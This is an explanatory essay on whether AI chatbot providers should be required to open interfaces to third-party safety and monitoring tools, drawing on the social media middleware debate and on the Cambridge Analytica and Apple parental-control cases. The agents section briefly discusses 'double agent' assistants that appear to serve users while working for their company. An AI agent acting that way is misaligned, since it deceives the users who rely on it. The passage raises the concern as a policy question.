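# Should AI Providers Be Required to Allow Third-Party Safety Tools?

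## What is a third-party safety tool for AI, and where can it attach today?

A third-party safety tool for AI is software, made by neither the user nor the company behind the AI system, that filters, blocks, labels, monitors or raises alerts about what people exchange with the system. Employers use such tools to keep staff from pasting confidential files into chatbots, and parents use them to watch over children. An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and offers it to the public or to other businesses, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. How much a tool can do depends mostly on the provider, which decides whether outside software gets an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. An access mandate would limit that choice by legally requiring providers to open an interface to qualifying outside developers.

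A parent might want an independent tool to warn them if their 15-year-old discusses self-harm with a chatbot. The tool has to get the conversation, recognise the dangerous part and alert the parent. Recognition usually falls to a guard model, a separate model that classifies the input or output of an AI system as allowed or not. Two measures of its performance are its false alarm rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. But the tool first needs access to the conversation, which other companies' rules can restrict.

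ChatGPT, like most large chatbots, has first-party controls, which are safety settings and filters that the provider builds and runs. This parent wants someone other than the provider to judge what is safe. That requires delegation, which is a user's or parent's permission for a third party to see or manage an account on their behalf. A third-party tool might only send alerts. If it could also hold back or rewrite a reply, it would count as middleware, which is third-party software that the user chooses and that changes what passes between the user and a platform.

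A message typed on a phone goes through the keyboard and the app, over the network to the app company's servers, and then to the model. The reply comes back the same way. Outside software can attach at several points on this route, and what it can do differs greatly from point to point.

| Where the tool attaches | What it can read | Block or report | Who consents | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
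| Around the developer API | Every input and output of one product | Both | The business that built the product, under its own terms with users | That business |
| Business compliance interface | Stored chats and files in an organisation's accounts | Report, sometimes delete afterwards | The organisation, which needs its users' consent | The organisation |
| Inside the consumer app | At most the snippets that the chatbot passes to an app | Neither, for the conversation as a whole | The user | The user or the provider |
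| On the device | Keystrokes, screen images, web pages or site addresses | Mostly report; some methods block a whole service | Whoever manages the device | Whoever manages the device, and sometimes a resourceful child |
| Inside the model | Word probabilities, activations, hidden reasoning | Both | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

### Around the developer API

A deployer is a business that builds its own product on a provider's model through the API, such as a tutoring service or a companion app. The deployer's servers sit between the user and the model, so the deployer can run each message and reply through a guard model before passing it on, and then refuse the message, replace the reply or call in a human. Enkrypt AI, which sells such checks, tells customers to place them inline, in the path that each request takes through the application. The check runs on the deployer's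 side, so the provider doesn't have to agree to it. Users have no say beyond accepting the product's terms.

Provider terms do limit third-party safety tools in one way. OpenAI lets business customers use its models' output to develop classifiers, as long as they do not distribute or sell those classifiers to others. A tutoring company can therefore train a self-harm filter on OpenAI output for its own use, but a vendor cannot rely on that permission to train a filter it sells to tutoring companies.

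An access mandate would add little here, because deployers can already read both sides of the conversation and block messages. The parent's problem is that the deployer decides whether to add a safety tool. If the 15-year-old uses a companion app built on another company's model, the company running the app could connect a self-harm monitor this week, but the parent cannot make it do so.

### Compliance interfaces for business customers

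Large employers already have roughly what the parent is asking for. OpenAI offers a compliance platform with ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, its plans for large organisations and for education. The platform supplies workspace logs to three kinds of outside software. eDiscovery tools collect records for lawsuits and audits, data loss prevention tools look for confidential material leaving the organisation, and security information and event management tools gather alerts from a company's systems. The platform launched with eight outside integrations and had 13 by the spring of 2026.

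Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models, the Compliance API, has many more integrations. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 new ones in May, and a later update put the total above 100. The vendors' software can retrieve chats, uploaded files and projects from Claude Enterprise. It first requests a list of chats, optionally filtered by user and date, and then fetches each chat's messages, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

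A tool that works this way retrieves conversations after they happen. It can report a conversation and, with the right key, delete it, but it cannot stop a reply from reaching the reader. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* describes one product, Nightfall AI, as monitor-only. Other vendors on the list advertise real-time enforcement, which at least some of them provide through software on the employee's own computer or in the browser. Cyberhaven, a data security company, warns customers that events may take up to 30 minutes to appear in OpenAI's compliance logs, a figure that covers 99% of events. A delay that is tolerable for a leaked spreadsheet might be too long for a teenager in crisis.

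The organisation holds the controls, and individual employees cannot turn access on or off. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may access, share and remove what users write, and the customer is responsible for obtaining users' consent. For ChatGPT Business, a separate plan, the terms give administrators control over workspace membership but do not mention access to content. At a Claude Enterprise customer, only one person, the Primary Owner, can turn the interface on or off, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*.

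Coverage also has gaps. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* excludes message content from products that developers build with an API key, so a safety tool can't use the interface to read conversations in a companion app that runs on Claude. Once a user deletes a chat in Claude, compliance tools can't retrieve its content either. According to Cyberhaven, OpenAI keeps deleted conversations available to such tools for up to 30 days.

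None of this helps the parent directly, but two of the biggest providers already give outside monitors a feed of conversations for paying organisations, which weakens the possible objection that a mandate would be technically infeasible. The harder part of extending this to families is probably verifying identity. An employer has a contract with the provider and its own list of staff, but a provider would have to check a stranger's claim to be a user's mother. OpenAI requires business customers to get a parent's consent before minors use its services. With that consent, a school with an Edu workspace could in principle connect a monitor in the parent's place, though the alerts would go to the school and cover only the school account.

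### Inside the consumer app

The parent has almost no way to connect a tool to the ordinary consumer version of a chatbot. The details vary by service, as does whether a 15-year-old should be using it.

ChatGPT is open to users aged 13 and over, but those under 18 need a parent's permission. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users may not share their login details or make their account available to anyone else, and may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". A monitoring company would break the first rule by logging in with a child's password and the second by copying the chats automatically. Employers can gain access in a way that parents cannot. If an adult opens an account on their own with a work email address, OpenAI may move it into the organisation's workspace, where an administrator can read its content.

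OpenAI lets outside developers build apps that run within ChatGPT, but these apps receive only what ChatGPT sends them, typically when the user asks for something the app can do. OpenAI's *Apps SDK*, the rules and manual for these developers, forbids an app to "pull, reconstruct, or infer the full chat log". A self-harm monitor needs the running conversation, so this rule excludes it even if the family has agreed to everything. The rule has a sensible purpose, since it also stops a shopping app from reading a user's questions about a medical diagnosis. The SDK also forbids surveillance and behavioural profiling unless the developer discloses them, keeps them narrow and gives the user meaningful control. People can also use their ChatGPT account to log in to other services through Sign in with ChatGPT, but the information OpenAI lists as shared does not include transcripts, only the user's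 name, email address, profile photo and, where relevant, ChatGPT usage.

The remaining option is OpenAI's own alert. A parent who links accounts with a teenager may receive a notification after OpenAI's reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that this is not real-time monitoring, that the parent never gets the transcript, and that either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent in the case asked for an independent judge, but with this alert OpenAI decides what counts as serious.

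Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that, as of November 2026, Google's Gemini filtered its output for children but had no mechanism for reporting chat content to parents. They found signs that Google is building self-harm alerts, which would also be a first-party control.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a minimum age of 18 for using Claude and prohibit account sharing, scraping and automated access, except through an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it. A 15-year-old who uses Claude anyway does so on what looks like an adult's account, so a right of access for the parents of declared minors would not cover that account.

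Something similar happens at Character.AI, a companion app on which people chat with invented personalities. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported the company's October 2025 announcement that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Teenagers can still hold accounts. The terms recorded in 2026 by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, set the minimum age at 13, or 16 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. According to the company's safety centre, as captured by ConductAtlas in September 2026, a parent can get a weekly report of the time spent and the characters used most, but not of what anyone wrote, and only if the teenager sends an invitation. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned while the ban was coming in that users enter their own date of birth and can easily fake it. The teenagers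 who most need oversight may therefore be registered as adults.

None of these four services lets parents send conversations to a tool of their choice, so a mandate could change a good deal. It would still have to deal with children whom a service mistakes for adults.

### On the device

Companies that sell monitoring software to parents work around the closed app by collecting text on the child's phone. Their web pages are good evidence of how the products work, but because the pages are advertising, they don't reliably show how often the products catch anything.

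BrightCanary works through a keyboard that the parent installs on the child's iPhone. It analyses whatever the child types in any app, including chatbots, and sends an alert when the child types about something like self-harm (Paredes, 2025, *How Parents Can Monitor AI Companion Apps*). BrightCanary also promises parents "full transcripts" in *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, but a keyboard receives only what the child types, so either the transcripts omit the chatbot's replies or the product gets them some other way. For the parent in the case, the child's half of the conversation may be enough to trigger a warning. It is less useful when the chatbot gives harmful replies, as Matthew and Maria Raine alleged in 2025 when they brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, over the suicide of their son Adam.

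Screen capture can record both sides of a conversation with a chatbot. An app called LivingRoom for Families takes screenshots of a child's iPhone or iPad at intervals, whichever app is open, and sends them to the parent, according to Tech Lockdown, which recommends it for monitoring ChatGPT. The app misses anything that appears and scrolls away between screenshots, and somebody has to look through the pictures.

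Bark is one of the better-known companies in this market, and its coverage depends on the kind of phone. Bark (2025) announced that it could monitor only text chats in ChatGPT, on Android phones and on its own handset, the Bark Phone. The announcement did not include iPhones. Android lets an app with the right permission read text from other apps' screens and Apple's system does not, which probably explains the difference. Apple and Google therefore control what these tools can read on phones, and a mandate that bound only AI providers would not change that. For Character.AI, Bark suggested blunter measures in *Help! Why Is My Kid Talking to a Chatbot All the Time?* (Jordan, 2025), either limiting the hours when the child can use the app or blocking AI apps altogether.

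On a computer, a browser extension can read the chat page and hide or alter a reply before the child sees it. In practice, this is about the closest thing to middleware that a consumer chatbot allows, but it works only in that browser, not in the phone app.

Network filters are cruder. Bark Home lets parents manage which apps and sites work on the home Wi-Fi, and Scovell (2026) points out in *Why Parents Should Know About Sammy's Law* that it needs no platform's cooperation. Because chatbot traffic is encrypted, a filter on the router can detect that a phone is contacting ChatGPT but cannot read what the child is writing. It can therefore block the service but cannot send a warning about self-harm, and it does not work when the phone uses mobile data.

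The device's own approval system works earlier still. In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, Redeker (2026) recalls that when her daughter, then about seven, tapped on an advertisement for an AI friend app, the iPad sent an approval request to Redeker's phone, and no conversation took place. This approach suits a seven-year-old better than a 15-year-old whose parents accept chatbot use.

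Whoever controls the device, in practice the parent, gives consent, and these methods don't require the parent to tell the child. The child can avoid the tool by using another device, such as a friend's phone, or, if the tool is a keyboard, by switching back to the standard one. It is unclear whether these methods breach providers' terms. A program that copies ChatGPT's replies off the screen might fall under OpenAI's ban on automated extraction, but a keyboard that records the child's typing takes no output from OpenAI.

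They also collect much more than this parent wanted. BrightCanary's keyboard analyses messages to friends as well as to chatbots, and LivingRoom's screenshots show whatever is on the screen. Scovell complains that every monitoring app depends on what platforms allow it to see. Bark has a commercial stake in that complaint, since it backs Sammy's Law, a bill in Congress that would require large social media platforms to give such software access. But the complaint has some merit, because an interface that was confined to one chatbot account and sent only alerts about self-harm could collect far less about a child than a keyboard does. It is unclear whether families would then give up the keyboard.

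### Inside the model

Model internals are the signals inside a model that the user does not see, such as the probability it gave to each word, its activations (the numbers that pass between the layers of the network) and its hidden reasoning. For closed models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only the provider can attach a tool to them. Some developer APIs return word probabilities, but outsiders can see little else. Even the session transcripts that Anthropic's Compliance API gives large business customers omit "thinking blocks", the passages in which Claude works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit attempts to discover the underlying components of its models.

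Attaching a safety tool to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, requires no such permission. Whoever runs the model on their own machines can read every activation, attach any guard model, block a reply at any stage, or remove the safeguards. But the parent seldom runs the model, and a companion app that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is as closed to the parent as ChatGPT is. A mandate that bound only the companies that train models would miss that app, while one that bound whoever operates a chatbot for the public would cover it. Neither would help with a teenager who runs a model on a laptop, because the parent's tool would then have to run on the laptop itself.

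## What is the middleware argument, and does it carry over from social media to AI?

The most developed case for requiring companies to allow outside software comes from a debate about social media, where the concern was political speech rather than teenagers in crisis. In 2020 the Working Group on Platform Scale, made up of the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford, proposed that Facebook, Google and Twitter give up part of their control over what people see. Outside companies would supply "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers", a definition of middleware quoted in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024), a report on a later symposium about the idea. A user might choose one company to check the facts in a news feed and another to sort Amazon's results in favour of sustainable goods,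 and could replace either.

The group worried about the platforms' power over public debate, whoever held it. In *The Future of Platform Power*, an exchange of essays in the *Journal of Democracy*, Keller (2021) recalled that the group had compared this power to a loaded gun on a table and asked whether it was safe to leave it there. In the same exchange, Fukuyama (2021) asked readers how they would feel if a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch controlled Twitter, which Elon Musk bought the following year.

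The original paper left open how much the outside software should do. It could do anything from replacing Facebook's whole interface to adding labels to what Facebook shows, much as NewsGuard, a browser plug-in, rates the credibility of news sites. By 2021 Fukuyama had concluded that only the lighter kind was politically feasible. He also thought that platforms should keep filtering out pornography, graphic violence and incitement to crime themselves, because the work is difficult and expensive. This makes his argument harder to apply to child safety, since he left with the platforms much of the filtering that parents want outsiders to do.

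Several related proposals differ mainly in who has to act. Mike Masnick, a technology writer, called for "protocols, not platforms", meaning services built on shared open standards, like email, that no single company controls. Cory Doctorow, a writer and campaigner, defends adversarial interoperability, which means connecting a new product to an existing service without the owner's permission. The monitoring keyboards that parents install on children's phones already do something like this with chatbots. Keller, a former Google lawyer, proposed "Magic APIs", and in 2019 she suggested that Facebook let outside providers curate its news feed. Masnick's plan needs new services, and Doctorow's needs courts and legislators to stop platforms from suing people who connect without permission. Fukuyama's and Keller's plans need existing companies to give outside providers access, which a mandate could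 require.

### The case for a mandate, premise by premise

Pieced together from these authors and their successors, the argument for an access mandate has five premises:

1. A few companies set the rules for everyone.
2. Users' needs differ, so no single set of rules suits them all.
3. Outside developers can serve those needs.
4. The companies will not open their services unless the law makes them.
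5. The gains from opening exceed the costs.

Concentration is the easiest of these to document, but it is still disputed. Singh (2025), in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, points out that Facebook applies the same ranking algorithm to all its users, who have very little say over what it optimises for or which facts about them it uses. Facebook answers that users can easily switch to competitors such as TikTok and Snapchat. Singh replies that Facebook's share of users and of their time has stayed high, and that TikTok succeeded only by building a different product, based on videos from creators instead of posts from friends. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, did not hold a monopoly.

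The middleware argument can still hold after that ruling, because it depends only on leaving being hard. Zuckerman and Brickman (2024), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, explain that people can take their own posts away from Facebook but cannot recreate the experience elsewhere unless all their friends leave too.

Hardly anyone doubts that users' needs differ. Singh's examples range from free-speech absolutists, who want nothing removed, to parents who want all violent and sexual material gone. A critic might accept this and say that platforms should offer more settings themselves, but a company that depends on advertising has little reason to let users block liquor advertisements. Zuckerman, a recovering alcoholic, complained to Twitter that he could not block them. Twitter's revenue team promised to look into a fix, but nothing came of it.

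Bystanders pose a harder problem, because a tool that hides a stream of slurs from the person they target doesn't stop everyone else from reading them. Hogg and colleagues concede this. They expect large platforms to keep removing illegal, violent and threatening material for everybody, while users choose their own filters for the rest.

The premise about outside developers is probably the weakest. Keller, who supports middleware, showed why by listing four unsolved problems: whether outsiders can process a platform's data at all, how anyone gets paid, who bears the cost of judging content, and what happens to posts by a user's friends, who never agreed to share them with the company the user picked.

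Scale makes processing difficult. People post perhaps 500 million items a day on X (formerly Twitter), and Hogg and colleagues note that a service replacing X's ranking would have to choose among them in a fraction of a second. A filter is much easier to build because it checks only the posts the platform has already selected for one user. Another solution is to run the third party's code on the platform's own servers, so that private data never leaves them. That would also protect friends' posts, but the platform would have to become something like a cloud-computing company, and few platforms would do so without payment or a legal duty.

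Funding middleware is harder. Fukuyama's group thought regulators would have to force platforms to share their advertising revenue with middleware firms. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Fukuyama also wondered whether there were so few firms like NewsGuard because too few people wanted the product. Hogg and colleagues add that most people rarely change the default settings on social media, so a middleware firm has to offer enough to persuade them to do so.

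Judging content is also expensive because somebody has to understand it. When Keller wrote, Facebook had tens of thousands of people doing this work in dozens of languages. She suggested that middleware firms could share the groundwork. If a risqué Brazilian pop song went viral, for example, one firm would pay for a translation and the rest would look it up in a common database. But whoever fills the database influences every firm that relies on it, so users could end up with the same uniform judgement they were trying to escape.

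The Internet Content Rating Association, which collapsed in the early 2000s, had already tried to move control over web content from central gatekeepers to users, who would set their browsers to follow lists from curators they trusted. A churchgoer might subscribe to her church's block-list, or block most sexual content while using a list from Planned Parenthood to keep health information visible. The plan failed because no curators came forward. The work was hard and thankless, and the association gave them no way to earn money from it. Bluesky, a newer social network whose users can choose among independent labelling services, has had a milder version of this problem, with volunteer teams struggling to handle the volume of requests and some disbanding.

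Zuckerman and Brickman answer that working middleware now exists and has a growing number of users. Their examples include Tournesol, a browser extension that recommends YouTube videos based on comparisons made by its community, and Block Party, which let people on Twitter block harassers in bulk. These cases show that outsiders can meet a need, but the needs are mostly narrow, and none of the tools took over moderation for a whole platform.

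A mandate may not be necessary, because companies sometimes open their platforms when it is profitable. Steve Jobs at first resisted outside apps on the iPhone, and Apple then built an enormous business on them. Pressure from middleware itself may also make a mandate less necessary. Zuckerman and Brickman call middleware a "feature request with teeth", meaning that a working tool puts more pressure on a platform than a complaint does. Their laboratory released Gobo, a program that gathered a user's social media feeds in one place and explained why each post was there. Within a month, Facebook added a similar explanation. They don't think Facebook copied Gobo, only that seeing the feature in use may have settled an internal argument. If this kind of pressure worked reliably, a mandate would add little.

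Middleware that depends on a platform's permission is unreliable, because the platform can withdraw access. Block Party lost its bulk-blocking feature when Twitter raised the price of its API. Hallinan, Rothenstein and John (2025), in *Stuck in the middleware with you*, observe that large companies like Meta and ByteDance have shown little interest in fostering this kind of competition. Zuckerman and Brickman therefore want the law to require platforms above a certain size to keep an affordable API, priced at a reasonable multiple of what each operation costs. A platform that spends a hundredth of a cent to delete an account could not charge a developer a dollar for the same request. Singh would also ban platforms from offering their own recommendation algorithms, arguing that control would otherwise gradually return to the platforms.

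Fukuyama summarises three of the four responses to him in the *Journal of Democracy*, by Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, by Nathalie Maréchal, and by Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan, as arguing that middleware would not stem hate speech and conspiracy theories and might spread them further. He agrees that the danger is real but denies that either governments or companies may legitimately suppress lawful speech to remove it. He thinks middleware should stop platforms from artificially amplifying such material or silencing their opponents. This defends middleware as a way to spread power but leaves open whether it makes anyone safer. Someone who wants a mandate for the sake of safety has to show separately that the tools protect people.

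In *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control* (2024), Olivier Sylvain calls the campaign for middleware laudable but "mostly speculative and inapposite", arguing that it rests on a disproven theory that consumers can control their experience online. He adds that it draws reformers away from enforceable limits on how companies design their services and track their users. Zuckerman and Brickman, writing in the same journal, see middleware as a complement to regulation, and a legislature could pass both. Still, the evidence on default settings favours Sylvain. An optional tool protects only the people who seek it out, and the children most at risk may not have parents who do. This is a good reason not to rely on middleware alone, but it's a weak justification for refusing access to a family that has already found a tool and wants to use it.

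The balance of benefits and harms also varies by product, and Zuckerman and Brickman examine who gains and who loses from each. Nearly everyone gained from Block Party except the harassers. Grayjay gathers videos from eight services and strips out YouTube's advertisements, so viewers gain while YouTube, its advertisers and video creators lose income. Zuckerman and Brickman therefore propose that the law list protected uses, including privacy, accessibility and control over filtering, and that the Federal Trade Commission deal with products that do more harm than good. A mandate limited to safety tools would be a narrow version of that list, and its drawbacks would be easier to judge than those of middleware in general.

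### What changes when the service is a chatbot

Network effects keep people on social networks they dislike. The service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, and leaving means losing touch with them. Chatbots don't connect users to their friends, so someone who dislikes how ChatGPT handles a subject can ask Claude or Gemini instead and lose very little. Riley (2025), in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, saw no significant lock-in among general chatbots in August 2025, even though ChatGPT had most of the market. If the case for a mandate depends on users being locked in, it is therefore much weaker for chatbots than for social networks.

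The market is more concentrated one level down, among the companies that make the models. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* looked at the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. Nine in ten of the companies were built around AI, and nearly all of them depended on three providers' models. Those providers also sell competing applications. A family that leaves ChatGPT for a smaller app may still be using a model from one of the same few companies.

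Easy exit also helps only if another service offers what the user wants. None of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Character.AI lets a parent connect an independent monitor, so the parent of the 15-year-old gains nothing by switching. Boulos (2025) argues in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that antitrust law corrects the abuses of a monopoly, whereas the whole industry routinely refuses access. Boulos has a stake in this as head of policy at Imbue, which builds AI agents, but the observation fits the chatbot market well.

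A defender of the market could reply that chatbots are new and that some provider may yet open up to compete for parents. Large employers got their feeds of conversations without any mandate, presumably because they are valuable customers who asked for them. So the premise that companies won't open up unless forced is false for business accounts, though it has held so far for families. Whether it continues to hold depends on how much revenue parents can offer, and a teenager on a free account brings in little.

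Easy switching also makes safety tools easier to avoid, a problem that hardly arose in the social media debate. A teenager will put up with a monitored Instagram account because their friends are there, but has no comparable reason to stay on a monitored ChatGPT account when they can download another chatbot. A mandate that covered only the largest providers might therefore achieve less for AI than for social networks.

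Stored memory could bring lock-in back. ChatGPT can already refer to all of a user's past conversations, and Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect that an assistant with years of such knowledge will serve users so much better that they will find it very hard to leave. The natural remedy is portability, the right to take one's data to a competitor. Portability overlaps with an interface for safety tools, but they are different. Riley's version of portability covers both the chatbot's replies and the user's messages, and a monitor needs both. But a download that the user requests now and then would come too late for an alert.

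Conversations with chatbots are also intimate. Riley cites an April 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI, followed by organising one's life and finding purpose. People who confide in a chatbot have more to lose if its safeguards are bad or if an outside company leaks what they wrote.

A stronger reason to extend the argument to AI is that the provider controls the filters. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) describes the layers that shape a chatbot's answer: human ratings, AI "teachers" that align the model with a written set of principles, and then web search and the system prompt (standing instructions to the model). In a consumer chatbot, the provider decides all of these. A Facebook user who dislikes the ranking can at least go straight to a friend's page, but a chatbot user gets one reply, which the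 provider's choices have already shaped.

That same control limits what middleware can do. On social media, users write the posts and the platform sorts them, so Singh can propose that the platform keep the posts and let others sort them. A chatbot has no finished replies for an outsider to sort, and a law could hardly forbid OpenAI to decide how its own model answers. Outside software can work only on messages as they pass between the user and the model. It can make a chatbot stricter, but it cannot recover an answer that the model declined to give. This is a serious loss for Fukuyama, who wanted to loosen central control over what people may read, but a small one for buyers of safety tools, who want the chatbot to be stricter.

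Keller's four problems also look different for AI chatbots. A family's tool has to read one person's conversations, not 500 million posts a day. In 2021, Fukuyama did not know whether small firms could use AI to filter content on a platform's scale. A guard model can now do the first reading of a chat, though not necessarily accurately. Parents already pay for monitoring software like BrightCanary's, so the business does not depend on a share of advertising revenue. A private chat contains no friends' posts, although people do write about their friends. Only sharing a database of earlier judgments becomes harder. Millions of people hear the same viral song, so every middleware firm can use one translation, but a chatbot generates each reply afresh, so the tool has no earlier judgment to look up.

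An outside safety tool for a chatbot is easier to build than middleware for Facebook, but the competition argument for requiring chatbot providers to allow such tools is weaker. The case for a requirement therefore depends far more than it did for social media on the claim that one company should not be the only judge of what is safe for a particular user. That claim can hold even if no company has a monopoly.

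### AI agents as middleware

Some recent work proposes using AI agents as middleware. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human input, such as comparing flights or answering email. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish platform agents, which a large company controls and runs in its own interest, from agent advocates, which act only for the user. An advocate might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could visit a social network on the user's behalf, collect the posts and present them without advertising or tracking. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that competition regulators could forbid platforms from blocking such agents' access to the ordinary user interface, and perhaps require APIs for authorised agents. Blocking is already common, and Boulos reports that Amazon shuts out ChatGPT and other AI tools.

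In most of these examples the agent deals with a shop or a social network. *Rise of the Knowmebots* (Whitt, 2025) describes a case closer to chatbots, which Whitt calls vertical AI interoperability. A person's own agent would connect to a large institution's AI system, ask it questions and contest its decisions. Such an agent could also act as a safety tool by reading a chatbot's replies before the user does and holding some of them back.

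Agents partly address Sylvain's objection. User control has disappointed partly because it takes effort, and Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to take over much of that effort. A user could state a preference once, in plain words, instead of hunting through menus. But the user would then have to trust the agent. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody has solved how to keep an agent loyal to its user, and that a company that starts out building advocates for users may later find it more profitable to build something else. Whitt borrows the security expert Bruce Schneier's term "double agents" for assistants that appear to serve the user while working for the company behind them. He proposes that whoever runs the agent should owe the user legal duties of care and loyalty, roughly as a lawyer does to a client.

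Agents also depend on the companies they are supposed to check. A small firm can build one most cheaply on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the provider can then change its terms or prices. Kapoor and colleagues consider this arrangement too fragile and want public support for open-weight models. The dependence is more worrying for a safety tool, because an agent that uses OpenAI's own model to judge ChatGPT's replies is hardly independent.

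The case of the 15-year-old's parent raises a further question about whom the software should be loyal to. In nearly all of this work, from Fukuyama's feeds to Whitt's agents, people choose software to serve themselves, but here the parent chooses it for the teenager. An agent loyal to the teenager might refuse to report a conversation, while the teenager would see an agent loyal to the parent as a double agent. Zuckerman and Brickman cite the researcher danah boyd, who warned in discussing a proposed US child safety law that giving parents more control can harm young people whose parents abuse them. The middleware argument therefore most directly supports adults who want to filter their own chats, such as a recovering alcoholic who wants to avoid discussing wine. Extending it to families requires a separate argument about when a parent may decide for a teenager.

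## What happened when platforms closed their interfaces to outside tools?

Facebook, Twitter and Reddit all ran free APIs for years without a law requiring them to, and outsiders built thousands of products on them. All three later withdrew much of that access, so their early openness is weak evidence against the premise that companies won't open their services unless the law makes them. Apple removed or restricted most of the leading parental-control apps for the iPhone, then let many of them back. The companies' reasons varied, and some were good.

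### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Until 2015, an app that a Facebook user connected to their account could also collect information about that user's friends, who didn't have to agree and usually didn't know. Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist, built a personality quiz that a few hundred thousand people installed, and through it he collected information on 87 million people. As Zuckerman and Brickman recount, he gave the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which used it to target advertisements in the United States and Britain.

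Facebook had announced in 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, and existing apps lost that ability in the spring of 2015. By then Kogan had already collected the data he wanted. Within weeks of newspapers exposing the affair in March 2018, Facebook restricted access much further, cutting back the data outside apps could get from groups, events and pages.

The 2015 change is easy to defend, because people shouldn't be able to give away their friends' private data by taking a quiz. The 2018 restrictions are more debatable. Zuckerman and Brickman call Facebook's reasons understandable, but they think that, as a result, platforms often assume outside developers mean harm. Academics who studied public pages lost access to data, as marketers did. Facebook's API also doesn't let programs unfollow accounts in bulk, so Zuckerman's lab is rebuilding Unfollow Everything,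 a tool for people who want an emptier feed, as software that works without Facebook's cooperation.

The affair still comes up in debates over access mandates. In *Sammy's Law*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner and Inserra (2026) use it as a warning about the interface that the bill of that name would require of large social networks. The comparison is only partly fair. An interface that opened only the consenting user's own account would not have given Kogan 87 million profiles, but it would not have stopped him from passing on the data of the people who took the quiz. Once data has left the platform, its safety depends on whoever received it, however the API is designed.

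### Apple's parental-control apps

The Apple case is the closest parallel to AI safety tools because the software was for parents and Apple had a competing product.

For years, several parental-control companies relied on mobile device management (MDM), a technology that employers use to control staff phones remotely, to let parents block apps or content on a child's iPhone. Apple had reviewed and approved hundreds of versions of these apps. One of the best known, OurPact, said it had passed Apple's review 37 times with its use of MDM documented.

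In 2018 Apple released Screen Time, its own feature for limiting how long people, including children, use their devices. Over roughly the next year, it removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 leading apps for controlling screen time or children's phone use. The New York Times and the data firm Sensor Tower produced that count, which Tsai (2019) quotes in *Apple Cracks Down on Screen Time Apps That Use MDM*. Apple made some companies remove features and pulled other apps from its store.

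Apple defended itself in *The facts about parental control apps* (2019). It said that mobile device management (MDM) gave an outside company access to a child's location, app use, email accounts, camera permissions and browsing history, and that hackers could exploit it too. Apple added that it had given developers 30 days to submit a compliant version, and that the issue was security rather than competition.

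The risk was real because a parent who wanted phones off at bedtime was giving a small software company far more control over the device than the task required. Some of the apps used a VPN, which routes a phone's internet traffic through another company's servers. One commenter quoted by Tsai pointed out that the app maker could therefore access all of the child's traffic. The keyboards that parents now install to monitor chatbots also give their makers more access than the monitoring requires.

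The developers gave a different account of Apple's conduct. OurPact said Apple removed its child app without notice. It also said that Apple's guidelines did not mention MDM, that it had been willing to use a narrower interface, and that Apple had refused to discuss creating one. Another developer complained to Apple that it had spent more than $200,000 building an app and another $30,000 fixing the problem Apple identified, and that Apple then said it would no longer support parental-control apps in its store. Apple cited an app called Moment as an example of what it still allowed. Moment asked users to take a screenshot of their battery settings every day and used it to identify which apps they had used.

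Critics thought Apple was removing rivals to Screen Time. The House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee later investigated, and the committee obtained internal emails. In them, Apple's communications staff asked Tim Cook, the chief executive, to approve a "narrative" that the removals were about children's privacy. After receiving a link to the Times article, a marketing vice president wrote, "This is quite incriminating. Is it true?" These emails are weaker evidence against Apple than they seem, because a press office drafts a narrative whether or not it is true, and the vice president was only asking whether the article was accurate.

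Apple's reinstatement of many of the apps in June 2019 is better evidence. It came on the same day that news broke of a possible Justice Department antitrust investigation. Apple's revised guideline, quoted by AppleInsider, allowed MDM for parental controls "in limited cases" and made developers promise not to sell, use or disclose the data to third parties. One developer said that almost nothing in the technology had changed. Presumably the same promise could have been enough the year before. The committee concluded that Apple had used privacy "as a sword to exclude rivals".

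Benjamin Mayo, another writer whom Tsai quotes, doubted the competitive motive. He found the timing almost too convenient but saw no real incentive for Apple to favour Screen Time over other companies' apps. Both accounts may be partly right, since Apple could have been sincerely worried about MDM and still have tolerated it until it had its own tool to offer parents. A mandate with a security exception would face the same difficulty, because someone other than the provider would have to judge whether a given security reason was good enough.

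OurPact returned to the store in July (Tsai, 2019, *Apple Reverses Course on MDM and Parental Control Apps*), but the reversal came too late for other apps that had already shut down.

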